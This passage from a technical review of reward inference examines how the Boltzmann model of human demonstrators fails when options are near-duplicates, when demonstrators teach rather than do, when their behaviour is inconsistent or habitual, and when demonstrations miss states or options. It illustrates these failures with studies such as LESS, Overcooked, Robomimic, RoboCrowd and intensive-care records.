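The odds between two options depend only on β and the difference in their values, so the other options don't affect them. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and Luce built his choice rule on it. The Boltzmann formula satisfies it exactly, although Cundy and Filan write that the model violates it. The problem for the model is that people's choices don't satisfy this property.

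Suppose A and B are equally good options, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding nine equally good near-copies of B, such as routes that differ from it by a centimetre, lowers the probability of A to 1/11. A real person who was undecided between going left and going right would hardly become less likely to go left because there were more near-identical routes on the right.

The same fault distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the person still picks A half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the ten versions of B, picking each version 1/20 of the time. The person then picks A ten times as often as any one version of B, so the learner infers that they value A more than each version by ln(10)/β, or about 2.3/β, even though they value all the options equally.

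Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, when he reviewed Luce's book. He imagined a choice between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. If a listener picks the Debussy 60 per cent of the time against either Beethoven recording alone, Luce's rule gives the Debussy only a 3/7 chance, or 43 per cent, when all three are on offer. The rule therefore predicts that adding a second recording of the same symphony would make this listener choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

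The objection applies to the trajectory version of the model, but not to the action-value version when all the near-copies begin with the same move.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that near-copies are the normal case for physical movement. A robot arm can follow a continuum of paths, and most of them have many close neighbours. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few. Their model, whose name stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides the weight of each trajectory by the number of trajectories that resemble it:

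P(ξ) ∝ exp(β × R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here R(ξ) is the return of trajectory ξ, and the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself. The similarity s is 1 for two trajectories with identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. Ten identical versions of B each have a sum of 10, so together they count as one option and A keeps its probability of 1/2. Versions that are only partly similar are discounted less. If three versions of B each have a similarity of 0.5 to the other two, every version has a sum of 2, and A gets 1/(1 + 3/2), or 0.4, compared with 0.25 under the Boltzmann model.

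The idea comes from a rule that the economists Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer proposed in 2014, in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "Beethoven", and then an option that has it. Bobu and colleagues used a sample of trajectories to automatically set the *bandwidth*, which is how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. If the bandwidth is very large, all trajectories are equally similar and the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model. The same happens if the bandwidth is very small and no two trajectories have identical features.

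In an online test of LESS, 80 people were asked to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid, and three were excluded for failing an attention check. One group chose between a left path and a right path of the same length, with a worse path through the obstacle as the attention check, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group saw two more paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent (15 people out of 37), which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest error in LESS. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. Choosing from a few paths on a screen is also quite different from steering a cup across a table.

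Bobu and colleagues then simulated demonstrators on a grid with two objects, using eight rewards and 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model. Whether the demonstrators followed LESS or the Boltzmann model, the learner inferred the reward better by using the same model. Neither model has an advantage apart from its fit to real behaviour. The simulations also showed that a Boltzmann learner draws too weak a conclusion from a demonstration with many near-copies, because they reduce the probability the model gives it, and too strong a one from a demonstration with few.

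In a third study, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. Such an arm has too many possible paths to list, so a learner approximates the partition function with a random sample of them. The researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples and measured how much the results varied. For single demonstrations of the laptop task, results from LESS varied significantly less than those from the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, results from LESS varied more. Results that vary less are not necessarily more accurate, and the participants' true rewards were unknown.

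### A demonstrator who is teaching

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A person who wants the robot to notice the laptop may steer around it in an exaggerated arc. The extra distance lowers the return, so the Boltzmann model treats it as an error.

Ho, Littman and colleagues modelled this difference in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). A person who is *doing* a task follows the action-value version of the Boltzmann model. A person who is *showing* it picks trajectory ξ with probability proportional to P(R | ξ)^α, where P(R | ξ) is the probability that a Boltzmann learner would give to the true reward R after watching ξ, and α sets how hard the person tries to make the reward clear.

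In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach a given goal, while others had to show a partner which one it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the path that best distinguished their goal from the others. People who had to show their goal took that path on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

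The second experiment had 58 participants and a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and all the participants knew which were safe. Those who were showing crossed a greater variety of safe tiles, and returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others. The showing model fitted their behaviour better than the standard model, even when the researchers let the standard model be more random.

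Even so, a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that every demonstrator is simply doing the task, came closer to the true reward when it learned from people who were showing how to do it. A detour over orange tiles is good evidence that orange is safe, whatever the person's reason for making it. Departing from the assumed model can therefore help the learner. Here it did not hurt the demonstrators either, because safe tiles carried no penalty and both groups earned about the same number of points.

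A learner could also allow for teaching, but it may then misjudge whether the person is a teacher or a doer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the risk with a robot that must infer whether it may cross a lawn. If walking on the grass is allowed, a doer is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is a doer, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it is certain that the grass is forbidden, and it may be wrong if the person was in fact a doer.

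Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a doer for a teacher can never give a better result than mistaking a teacher for a doer. Suppose the person is teaching, but the robot assumes a doer. If the person stops teaching and simply does the task, the result cannot improve, because teaching means choosing behaviour that works at least as well with this robot as simply doing the task. If the robot then switches to assuming a teacher, the result still cannot improve, because its previous assumption was correct. The proof assumes that the robot makes the best use of its assumption and that the person's teaching does no harm.

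They tested this on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, mistaking doers for teachers was significantly worse than mistaking teachers for doers. But even with people who were teaching, the robot that assumed doing was slightly more accurate than the robot that assumed teaching, though not significantly. With simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, the robot that assumed teaching was more accurate.

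Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the accuracy of the other robot hardly changed. This drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so the people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the robot a mixture of the two models did not help either, although the mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone.

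Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, had more success accounting for uncertainty about how a person teaches, but only in simulation. Their robot learns where to draw the line between short and long screws by watching a person point at short ones. The person may deliberately choose the longest short screw, which nearly determines where the line should go, or may choose any short screw at random. A robot that kept a probability for each strategy and updated it after every choice made fewer sorting errors than one that assumed the same strategy for everyone. However, each simulated person used one of two strategies the robot already knew, while the teachers in the tile experiment did not fit such strategies as neatly.

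Milli and Dragan also give an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better infers rewards worse. There are two possible rewards and three behaviours, and only the middle behaviour can occur under either reward. Of nine demonstrations, three come from people with the first reward, and one of these shows the middle behaviour. The other six come from people with the second reward, and two of these show it. One model matches these frequencies by giving the middle behaviour a probability of 1/3 under both rewards, so seeing that behaviour doesn't help the robot tell the rewards apart. Another model wrongly raises the probability to 2/3 under the second reward. This model makes the nine demonstrations four times less likely, but it gives the nine true rewards a higher probability given the demonstrations, 0.148 against 0.125.

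The less accurate model does better only because the robot started with even odds on the two rewards, when twice as many people had the second as the first. With the right starting odds, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the less accurate one 0.128. A model that predicts people better can fail to improve the inference when another part of the learner is wrong, which is usually the case in practice.

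### The case for the model and the objections to it

The maximum-entropy derivation supports the Boltzmann model as the most cautious guess when the learner has only the demonstrator's average feature counts. Learners usually have more than that, because recordings also show details such as whether the person keeps repeating the same odd route. The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. If there is one route on the left and ten near-copies on the right, spreading probability evenly over routes puts 10/11 of it on the right, while spreading it evenly over sides puts half there. Choosing the list is therefore an assumption about how the person sees the task. The derivation from satisficing has the same weakness, because it also maximises entropy over a list.

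A different justification starts from the cost of thinking. Cundy and Filan cite work by Ortega and Braun, published in 2013, in which a person begins with some initial probability p₀(c) of taking each option. Moving away from these probabilities takes effort, which the model measures by *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best compromise between value and effort is

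P(c) ∝ p₀(c) × exp(β × v(c)),

where β is larger for a person who can afford more effort. This is the Boltzmann model if the person starts out indifferent between all the options. People with habits do not. If habit alone would make someone take one route nine times as often as another, a learner that assumes initial indifference will mistake the habit for a difference in value of ln(9)/β, or about 2.2/β. The argument also charges the person only for changing their probabilities and takes the values v(c) as given. Working out the return of every route is itself a large part of the effort, and people often avoid it by considering only a few familiar options.

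The practical argument for the model is that its assumptions make inference manageable, letting a learner fit a few reward weights to a small number of demonstrations. Laidlaw and Dragan contrast this with imitation methods, which need a lot of human data from the same environment. When the designer already knows most of the reward, a Boltzmann model can help a robot assist someone after watching them during a single task. But Laidlaw and Dragan also report that in some environments the model predicts people no better than a random baseline. The model is easy to compute, which is a reason to try it first but not evidence that the inferred reward is right.

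In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of people should be personal, contextual and dynamic, though they concede that simple models are used mainly because they are tractable and that realistic ones will probably make learning harder. An expert may be able to give a nearly perfect demonstration where a novice can only judge someone else's. A doctor may assess a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose interest during a session. All of this counts against a single fixed β. The paper offers arguments and 18 research questions but no new model or experiment, so it doesn't establish that more realistic models would lead to better inferences.

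Milli and Dragan's more elaborate model of teachers described the average teacher better but was worse for inferring rewards. Anyone proposing a replacement for the Boltzmann model would therefore need to test it on people whose reward the experimenter knows. The tile experiment met this condition because it paid participants for points. In the robot-arm study the participants' reward was unknown, so the study could show that LESS gave steadier answers about the coffee mug but not that the answers were closer to what people wanted.

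## Inconsistent demonstrations

If someone carries the cup around the laptop on Monday and over it on Tuesday, they have handled the same situation in two ways, so their demonstrations are *inconsistent*. Pooled demonstrations from two people can also be inconsistent, even if each person always takes the same route, when they disagree about which route is better. The Boltzmann model treats both cases as random noise whose strength depends on β. Inconsistency has at least five causes, and random noise is a good description of only some of them.

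### Five causes

The simplest cause of inconsistency is a random slip, such as a twitch of the hand or a moment's inattention. The Boltzmann model can account for slips as long as those that lose more reward are rarer and one slip does not make the next more likely.

A person may also know several equally good ways to do the task. If they don't mind whether the arm passes a vase on the left or the right, and the reward gives both sides the same return, the model assigns both the same probability and the learner infers nothing false. But the features must be able to express that either side is fine. Suppose the designer's only feature is the squared distance from a preferred line across the table. The person passes 15 centimetres to the left of the vase half the time and 15 centimetres to the right the other half. The line that best fits these demonstrations is their average, which runs through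 the vase.

People also improve with practice and get worse as they tire. A learner can account for this by giving β a separate value for each stage of the session. The usual method uses one β for all the demonstrations and ignores their order. Five trips across the laptop followed by five trips around it therefore produce the same estimate as ten trips that alternate between the two routes, even though the first pattern suggests that the person discovered a better route halfway through.

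When several people demonstrate, they may differ in skill or in their goals. If they differ only in skill, and each person chooses better options more often than worse ones, their pooled choices will still rank the options correctly, although the estimated gaps between the options will be wrong. Models that estimate each person's expertise can reduce this error. Differences in goals are more serious, because no single reward describes everyone, and the reward that best fits the pooled demonstrations may not match what any of them wants.

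Finally, behaviour can look inconsistent because the recording leaves out something the person saw. Someone who carries a cup over the laptop only when its lid is closed is following a strict rule, but a robot that records only the cup's position cannot detect it. The economists' version of the Boltzmann model, in which each action's value includes an amount hidden from the observer, allows for missing information, but it assumes that the hidden amounts are independent from one choice to the next. That assumption fails here if the lid stays closed all morning, because the same hidden fact then affects every choice.

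### Consistent mistakes

A demonstrator can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a person wants to keep a cup 20 centimetres from a laptop, but the camera angle makes the gap look larger than it is. They steer the cup past at an average distance of about 12 centimetres, with a standard deviation of only 1 centimetre. This is a *systematic error*, which doesn't average out because it recurs in the same direction. With a hundred demonstrations, the learner could estimate the 12-centimetre average to within about a tenth of a centimetre, but that average would still be about 8 centimetres less than the distance the person wants.

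Suppose a person wants a distance of 20 centimetres but consistently demonstrates a different one. Another person wants the same distance but has a shaky hand, so their demonstrations scatter widely around 20 centimetres. The second person's average is right, although any single demonstration may be far off. A designer who kept only the most consistent demonstrator would keep the one with the wrong distance. Finding that error requires some independent evidence of what the person wanted, which a measure of consistency does not provide.

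### How variation passes for indifference

The Boltzmann model turns the spread of a person's behaviour into an estimate of how much they care. Let x be the cup's distance from the laptop in centimetres, let x0 be the distance the person prefers, and let the return be −w(x − x0)². The weight w expresses how much the person minds a departure from x0. With β = 1, the model gives x a probability density proportional to

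exp(−w(x − x0)²).

A normal distribution with mean x0 and variance σ² has a density proportional to

exp(−(x − x0)² / (2σ²)).

The two are the same when w = 1/(2σ²). Maximum likelihood estimates x0 as the average recorded distance and w as 1 divided by twice the average squared deviation from that average. If the standard deviation σ doubles, the inferred weight falls to a quarter, whatever caused the spread.

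| Demonstrators | Average distance | Standard deviation | Inferred w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who prefers 20 cm | 20 | 2 | 0.125 |
| The same person with a shakier hand | 20 | 4 | 0.031 |
| Two people who prefer 10 cm and 30 cm, each with a standard deviation of 2 | 20 | 10.2 | 0.005 |
| One person who misjudges the distance | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two people in the third row are each as careful as the person in the first row. Pooling their demonstrations reduces the inferred weight to about one twenty-sixth of what either person's would give alone, and produces a preferred distance of 20 centimetres, which suits neither of them. The person whose distance is wrong gets the largest weight.

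If someone doesn't care how far the cup is from the laptop, that distance will vary in their demonstrations, and the learner should give it little weight. But a shaky hand or disagreement between demonstrators can produce the same spread even when people do care about the distance.

If all features of the demonstrations are equally noisy, the harm is small, because the weights shrink together and only the scale of the reward changes, not the ranking of routes. Uneven noise changes the ranking. Suppose a person cares equally about the cup's distance from the laptop and its height above the table, but their hand is less steady sideways, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres in distance and 2 in height. The learner infers that height matters four times as much. On a crowded table where the arm has to give up 10 centimetres in total, the person would give up 5 of each, but the robot gives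 up 8 centimetres of distance and 2 of height. Some remedies therefore treat each feature separately.

More data does not fix this, because an IRL learner treats the size of the random deviations as evidence about the reward. Extra recordings only make it more certain of the same low weight. They do help a robot that copies the average path, since the deviations cancel out.

A choice between two routes can mislead a learner in the same way. In the cup task, going around the laptop is better than going across by w − 1.71. Suppose one person doesn't mind the laptop, so w = 0, and for another w = 3.42. Their preferences are equally strong but opposite. With β = 3, each takes their preferred route more than 99 per cent of the time. If each makes five trips, the robot will most likely see five trips across and five around. The estimated gap is ln(5/5)/β, which is zero for any β, so the robot infers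 a penalty of 1.71 and treats the routes as equally good. A split of 500 to 500 would make it more confident that nobody has a preference.

### Habits in a cooking game

People tend to repeat their own mistakes, so in this respect they are more consistent than the Boltzmann model predicts. Laidlaw and Dragan built this tendency into a demonstrator model called the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. It assumes that a person chooses a whole policy π with probability proportional to exp(β × J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The person then keeps to that policy, so each action is evidence about how they will act later.

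In the earlier example of three routes to work, B is worth 3, A is worth 2 and the third route is worth 0. Suppose that each possible policy takes one favourite route 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, and let J be the expected return for one day, with β = 1. Before seeing any choices, the learner assigns a probability of 29 per cent to the person taking A. This rises to 80 per cent after the person takes A on one day, and to 90 per cent after four days on A. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, the probability stays at 26 per cent throughout.

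Habits also change how much the learner should infer about a reward. Suppose A and B are the only routes, and the learner doesn't know whether A is 1 better or 1 worse than B. Under the ordinary model with β = 1, each trip on A multiplies the odds that A is better by 2.7, so four trips multiply them by about 55. If the person chose a habit once and repeated it without fail, all four trips together multiply the odds by only 2.7.

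Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. The games lasted about three minutes and used three kitchen layouts. The reward was known because everyone was trying to deliver soup, so the test measured only how well the model predicted each player's next action.

There are far too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training favoured policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from everything a player had done so far, all without human data.

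In all three kitchens, neither the Boltzmann model nor an optimal player trained by playing with itself predicted people's actions better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a behaviour-cloning model that had learned from other people's games in the same kitchens. In several places in the recordings, a player returns to the same state and takes the same inefficient action each time, but the Boltzmann model keeps predicting a different one.

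The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the players' recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" often. Laidlaw and Dragan found that this was why a version of their method with no information about the reward seemed to rival the best models. When they left out the "stay" actions, that version did badly and the Boltzmann model's predictions improved, though they remained worse than those of the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. They also set β to 10 for both Boltzmann models because noisier simulated players earned almost nothing, not because that value fitted the human players best.

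Some of the advantage may not come from habits. In a simpler test, simulated people walked around an obstacle to pick apples, and each took their usual side between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. The policy distribution made better predictions than the ordinary model even for people who picked a side at random, because it learned that nobody turned back halfway.

Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. This goes further than their evidence, because they did not infer any rewards. Milli and Dragan's results with teachers are another reason for caution. Still, the Overcooked players' behaviour weakens the case for treating errors as independent noise.

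### Operators of different skill

Most measurements of how demonstrations vary come from imitation learning, where a robot copies actions without inferring a reward. These measurements show how much people differ when they control a robot, which also matters for IRL. The robots' success rates are less relevant to IRL, because copying a clumsy movement is a different failure from misjudging its purpose.

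Robomimic is a widely used collection of demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which compares six learning methods on five simulated and three real tasks. For most tasks in one part of the collection, a single proficient operator gave 200 demonstrations by remote control. For the mixed part, six operators gave 50 demonstrations each. The researchers sorted these operators by skill into three pairs, labeled "better", "okay" and "worse".

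Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, used these recordings to test whether consistency predicts how well a robot learns. For every recorded step, they gathered the other steps that began in nearly the same state and measured how far the action was from the group's average, calling the mean squared difference *action variance*. They also measured *state similarity*, the average share of the recordings that lie close to any given state, which is low when the demonstrations cover varied situations. The table shows the results for fitting a square nut onto a peg and moving a can. Success is the percentage of trials that the trained robot completed.

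| Task and operators | Success | Action variance | Steps per demonstration | State similarity (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, proficient | 58 | 0.073 | 150 | 0.8 |
| Nut, better | 36 | 0.062 | 190 | 1.8 |
| Nut, okay | 12 | 0.099 | 250 | 1.7 |
| Nut, worse | 2 | 0.061 | 350 | 1.2 |
| Can, proficient | 96 | 0.051 | 115 | 1.0 |
| Can, better | 56 | 0.066 | 140 | 2.1 |
| Can, okay | 40 | 0.079 | 180 | 2.4 |
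| Can, worse | 22 | 0.063 | 300 | 2.0 |

Success doesn't consistently fall as action variance rises, as it would if inconsistency were the main problem. It falls with rising variance from the "better" to the "okay" operators in both tasks, but the "worse" operators break the pattern. In the nut task they had the lowest variance of anyone, yet the robot that learned from them almost always failed. Demonstration length tracks success exactly in both tasks, while state similarity doesn't track it at all. The proficient operator's results are hard to compare with the rest because that data set is twice as large.

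Belkhale and colleagues noticed that the "worse" operators used very different strategies, such as gripping the nut at various points instead of by its handle. They suspect that a measure based on single steps misses differences that develop over a whole movement. Slow operators may also get low scores because they move less at each step, which leaves less room for variance. A low score therefore doesn't show that the demonstrations use the same strategy, let alone that they are good.

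The same researchers ran a controlled test in which a scripted demonstrator steered a point around an obstacle. They added random disturbances either to the environment or to the demonstrator's own actions, and matched the amounts so that both sets of demonstrations covered the same range of states. Robots trained on ten demonstrations and tested with the smallest disturbance succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials when the training disturbances had come from the environment, but in only 78 to 89 per cent when they had come from the demonstrator. With 1,000 demonstrations, robots trained on the demonstrator's disturbed actions improved clearly at two of the four noise levels and did slightly worse at the other two, with success rates from 87 to 97 per cent.

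For imitation, then, extra data only partly made up for noisy actions. IRL also depends on identifying the source of the variation. A learner given the transition probabilities can attribute environmental disturbances to chance, but it treats the effects of a shaky hand as part of the person's choices, however many demonstrations it has.

### Demonstrations from a crowd

Pooling demonstrations becomes riskier when the demonstrators choose their own goals. For *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card operate it. The 231 people who tried it produced 817 recordings. Two tasks were available each day, and most tasks involved fetching sweets that people could keep.

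People spent 54 per cent of their time on the set tasks, 10 per cent on a tutorial and 36 per cent on free play. In the simplest scene, with two bins of sweets, free play took up just over half the time, and some people tried to make the robot unwrap a sweet. A learner that assumed everyone was trying to fetch sweets would have to treat the free play as extreme noise, though the players may have been doing exactly what they wanted.

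Even on the set tasks, people seemed to want more than the sweets. When the same sweet was available from an open bin or a sealed bag, people spent about four times as long on the bag. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that the harder task was more interesting. Part of the difference must come from the bag taking longer to open, because they measured time rather than attempts. But under a reward based only on sweets and time, every choice of the bag would be a mistake.

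The researchers also rated every segment by hand, from 0 for free play to 3 for the best work on a task. A score of 3 required smooth movements and at most two retries. Segments scored 1 if the person retried any part more than four times, dropped a sweet on the table, or did the task very differently from the expert, for instance by using the opposite arm. The lowest task score therefore covers both clumsiness and a different strategy that may have worked well. A designer of an imitation system might reasonably want to avoid both, but an IRL learner that took the score as a measure of β would wrongly assign left-handed people a low β, as if they were careless.

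Asking people how they did is only a partial check on quality. After each turn, users rated whether the robot had done the task the way they wanted. Users who gave low ratings had lower quality scores on average, but those who gave high ratings had scores across the whole range.

Mixing the crowd's task recordings with expert demonstrations made the trained robot worse on four of the six tasks. Its score for dispensing jelly beans into a cup fell from 48.9 to 8.9 out of 100. When the robot trained on the mixture first and then on expert data alone, it beat a robot trained only on expert data on four of the six tasks. The crowd's recordings could therefore be useful for initial training, whose effects the later training partly overrode. A reward fitted to all the recordings at once has no later stage, so the crowd's variation directly affects its weights.

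Another approach is to discard some demonstrations. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, point out that even successful demonstrations can teach a robot unreliable strategies. For example, a person may successfully pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon tends to slip when the robot copies that grip. Their method trains a robot on all the demonstrations, lets it attempt the task, and trains a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. It then drops the demonstrations that look more like the failures and trains the robot again. In tests on mixtures of better and worse demonstrations, this raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

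That result is useful for a robot learning to pick up spoons, but the filter selects demonstrations by what the robot can do rather than by what the person wants. It could also distort an inferred reward. Suppose the distances are normally distributed and a designer discards every demonstration more than one standard deviation from the average. The variance of the rest falls to about 29 per cent of its original value, and the inferred weight rises to 3.4 times what it was, although no one's preferences have changed.

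### Information missing from the recording

Doctors' decisions often look inconsistent in hospital records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly, but the data set doesn't include blood pressure. A standard IRL learner would infer that B is better and that doctors make a mistake in a quarter of cases. With β = 1, it would estimate the difference in reward between the treatments as ln(3), or about 1.1. A system that planned with this reward would give B to every patient, including those who need A.

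Benac and colleagues' method estimates how much information would have to be missing from the data for the doctors to be right. It fits one shared reward to the recorded data, then freezes that reward and adjusts it separately for each patient's record, raising or lowering the reward for particular actions in particular states. A penalty keeps the adjustments small. Their total size, averaged over the records, is the estimate of how much information could be missing. The method does not recover the missing information.

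They first checked it on simulated travellers whose turns depended on a fact hidden from the learner. Ordinary IRL predicted nearly every move away from the junctions but only 68 per cent of moves at a single junction. The adjustments raised this to 99.6 per cent. Their average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact controlled one junction, 1.1 when one fact controlled two, and 2.7 when two junctions each depended on a separate fact. The measure therefore responded to the amount of hidden information rather than the number of junctions it affected. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the adjustments also grew from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

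They then applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors could give fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both, or neither.

| Information available to the learner | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
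| All 14 recorded measurements and time | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

Adding measurements with little relevance to treatment hardly changed the result, while adding relevant ones more than halved the adjustments. This is what should happen if the method detects missing information that matters to the doctors' decisions.

The jump to about 90 per cent is weaker evidence. The method fits separate adjustments for each patient's record to the same actions they are meant to explain, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The remaining adjustments of 5.6 may represent something the doctors saw, but they could equally reflect different habits, different aims or plain mistakes, because the method assumes that the doctors were close to optimal. Benac and colleagues accept that choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more. Recording more of what doctors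 see at the bedside would help to settle it, since the adjustments should shrink if information was missing but not if the doctors simply disagree.

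## Demonstrations that miss parts of the state space

Someone who carries the cup along the same clear route on every trip gives the robot consistent demonstrations, but only of that route. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant states, actions or feature values that the demonstrations contain. Depending on what is missing and why, low coverage can leave the reward undetermined or lead the learner to a wrong one.

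### Coverage of states, actions and features

If we divide the tabletop into 100 squares with four possible moves from each, there are 400 state-action pairs. Every square is bare wood, paper or laptop, and these three surfaces are the features. The table compares three sets of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Squares visited | State-action pairs | Surfaces crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip of 12 moves from 12 different squares | 12% | 3% | 3 of 3 |
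| Trips that visit every square but always leave it by the same move | 100% | 25% | 3 of 3 |
| Every move from every square of a table with no laptop | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |

The last set covers its own table completely. It still has a gap if the robot will later work on tables with laptops.

Missing squares do less harm in IRL than in imitation, because an IRL learner can apply its three weights to any square with a known surface. A robot that copies actions has nothing to copy on the 88 squares that the single trip missed. The state similarity that Belkhale and colleagues measured in robot data sets is therefore a better guide to coverage for imitation than for IRL.

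Missing feature values, and missing combinations of them, matter more. Suppose the papers always lie beside the laptop, so that every trip crosses either one square of each or neither. Both features vary, but only the sum of their penalties affects the return. A penalty of 1 for paper and 3 for the laptop therefore fits the demonstrations as well as 3 for paper and 1 for the laptop. If the papers are removed, the two rewards give different penalties for crossing the laptop.

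Missing state-action pairs also make it harder to learn from the actions a person rejected, because the learner has to know where those actions would have led. A robot can predict how a cup on a table would move, but it is much harder to predict how a patient would have responded to a treatment that no doctor in the records gave.

### Five reasons for a gap

A recording might never show the cup above the laptop for any of several reasons, only some of which conflict with the Boltzmann model.

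| Reason for the gap | Does it violate the Boltzmann model? | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstrations | No | Leaves it uncertain |
| The start positions never lead there | No | Leaves it undetermined |
| The person avoids it on purpose | No | Lowers it, correctly |
| The person never considered it | Yes | Lowers it, without any evidence |
| The sensors missed the visits | No, but the recordings are a biased sample | Lowers it, wrongly |

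The Boltzmann model predicts gaps in small samples. If three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, there is a 70 per cent chance that none of ten trips uses the worst route. Because the model accounts for such gaps, the route's absence gives the learner only weak evidence about its value.

Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts each weight by the demonstrated feature count minus the count expected under the model. If no route from the start position can reach the laptop, both counts for the laptop are zero and its weight stays where the designer set it. If some routes cross the laptop and the person never takes them, the demonstrated count is still zero but the expected count is positive, so the learner keeps lowering the weight. The recordings are the same in both cases, and the results differ because the learner assumes a different set of available routes.

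Lowering the weight is right if the person knows those routes and dislikes them, but not if the routes never occurred to the person, because the choice set then includes options the person didn't consider. Cundy and Filan's traveller, for example, takes a taxi because a friend's bicycle never comes to mind.

Sensors can create the same false impression even when the demonstrator follows the model exactly. Suppose the camera cannot record the cup behind the laptop's screen, and the software deletes incomplete recordings. A person who goes behind the screen on half their trips will seem never to go there. Cleaning the data can have this effect too. When Ziebart and colleagues discarded taxi trips that were too circular, they also removed any evidence of drivers who had circled on purpose.

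### When absence passes for dislike

Suppose a person leaves a building 20 times and always uses exit A, although there is also an exit B. Let g be the value of A minus the value of B, with β = 1. If the person chooses between both exits, the probability of these 20 trips is

(1 / (1 + exp(−g)))^20.

This probability is about one in a million if g = 0, 8 per cent if g = 2 and 87 per cent if g = 5. It keeps rising towards 1 as g grows, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of g. The learner can always improve the fit by assuming that the person dislikes exit B a little more.

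A prior stops the estimate from growing for ever. With a standard normal prior, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable gap satisfies

20 / (1 + exp(g)) = g,

which gives g ≈ 2.1. The left side is the pull from the 20 trips and the right side is the resistance from the prior. Two trips would give a gap of 0.7, and 200 trips would give 3.9. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the original 20 trips would give 3.8. The estimate therefore depends on the designer's prior as well as on the person's behaviour.

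Suppose the person did not know that exit B existed. Exit A was then their only option, so they would take it with probability 1 whatever the value of B. No number of trips would be evidence about the gap, and the learner should keep its prior estimate of zero. If a queue lowers the value of exit A by 1.5, a robot that has mistakenly inferred a gap of 2.1 will still guide the person into the queue, while one with an estimate of zero will suggest exit B.

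The learner could allow for ignorance by starting with even odds on whether the person knows about exit B. Under the standard normal prior, someone who knows both exits has on average less than a 1 per cent chance of using A 20 times in a row. After the 20 trips, the learner would be over 99 per cent sure that the person doesn't know about B. But someone who knows B and detests it would produce the same recordings, and this learner would mistake their dislike for ignorance. Telling the person about B and watching the next trip would reveal far more than another 20 recordings.

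### Wrong choice sets

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the one in flashy packaging, which costs more and contains less, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

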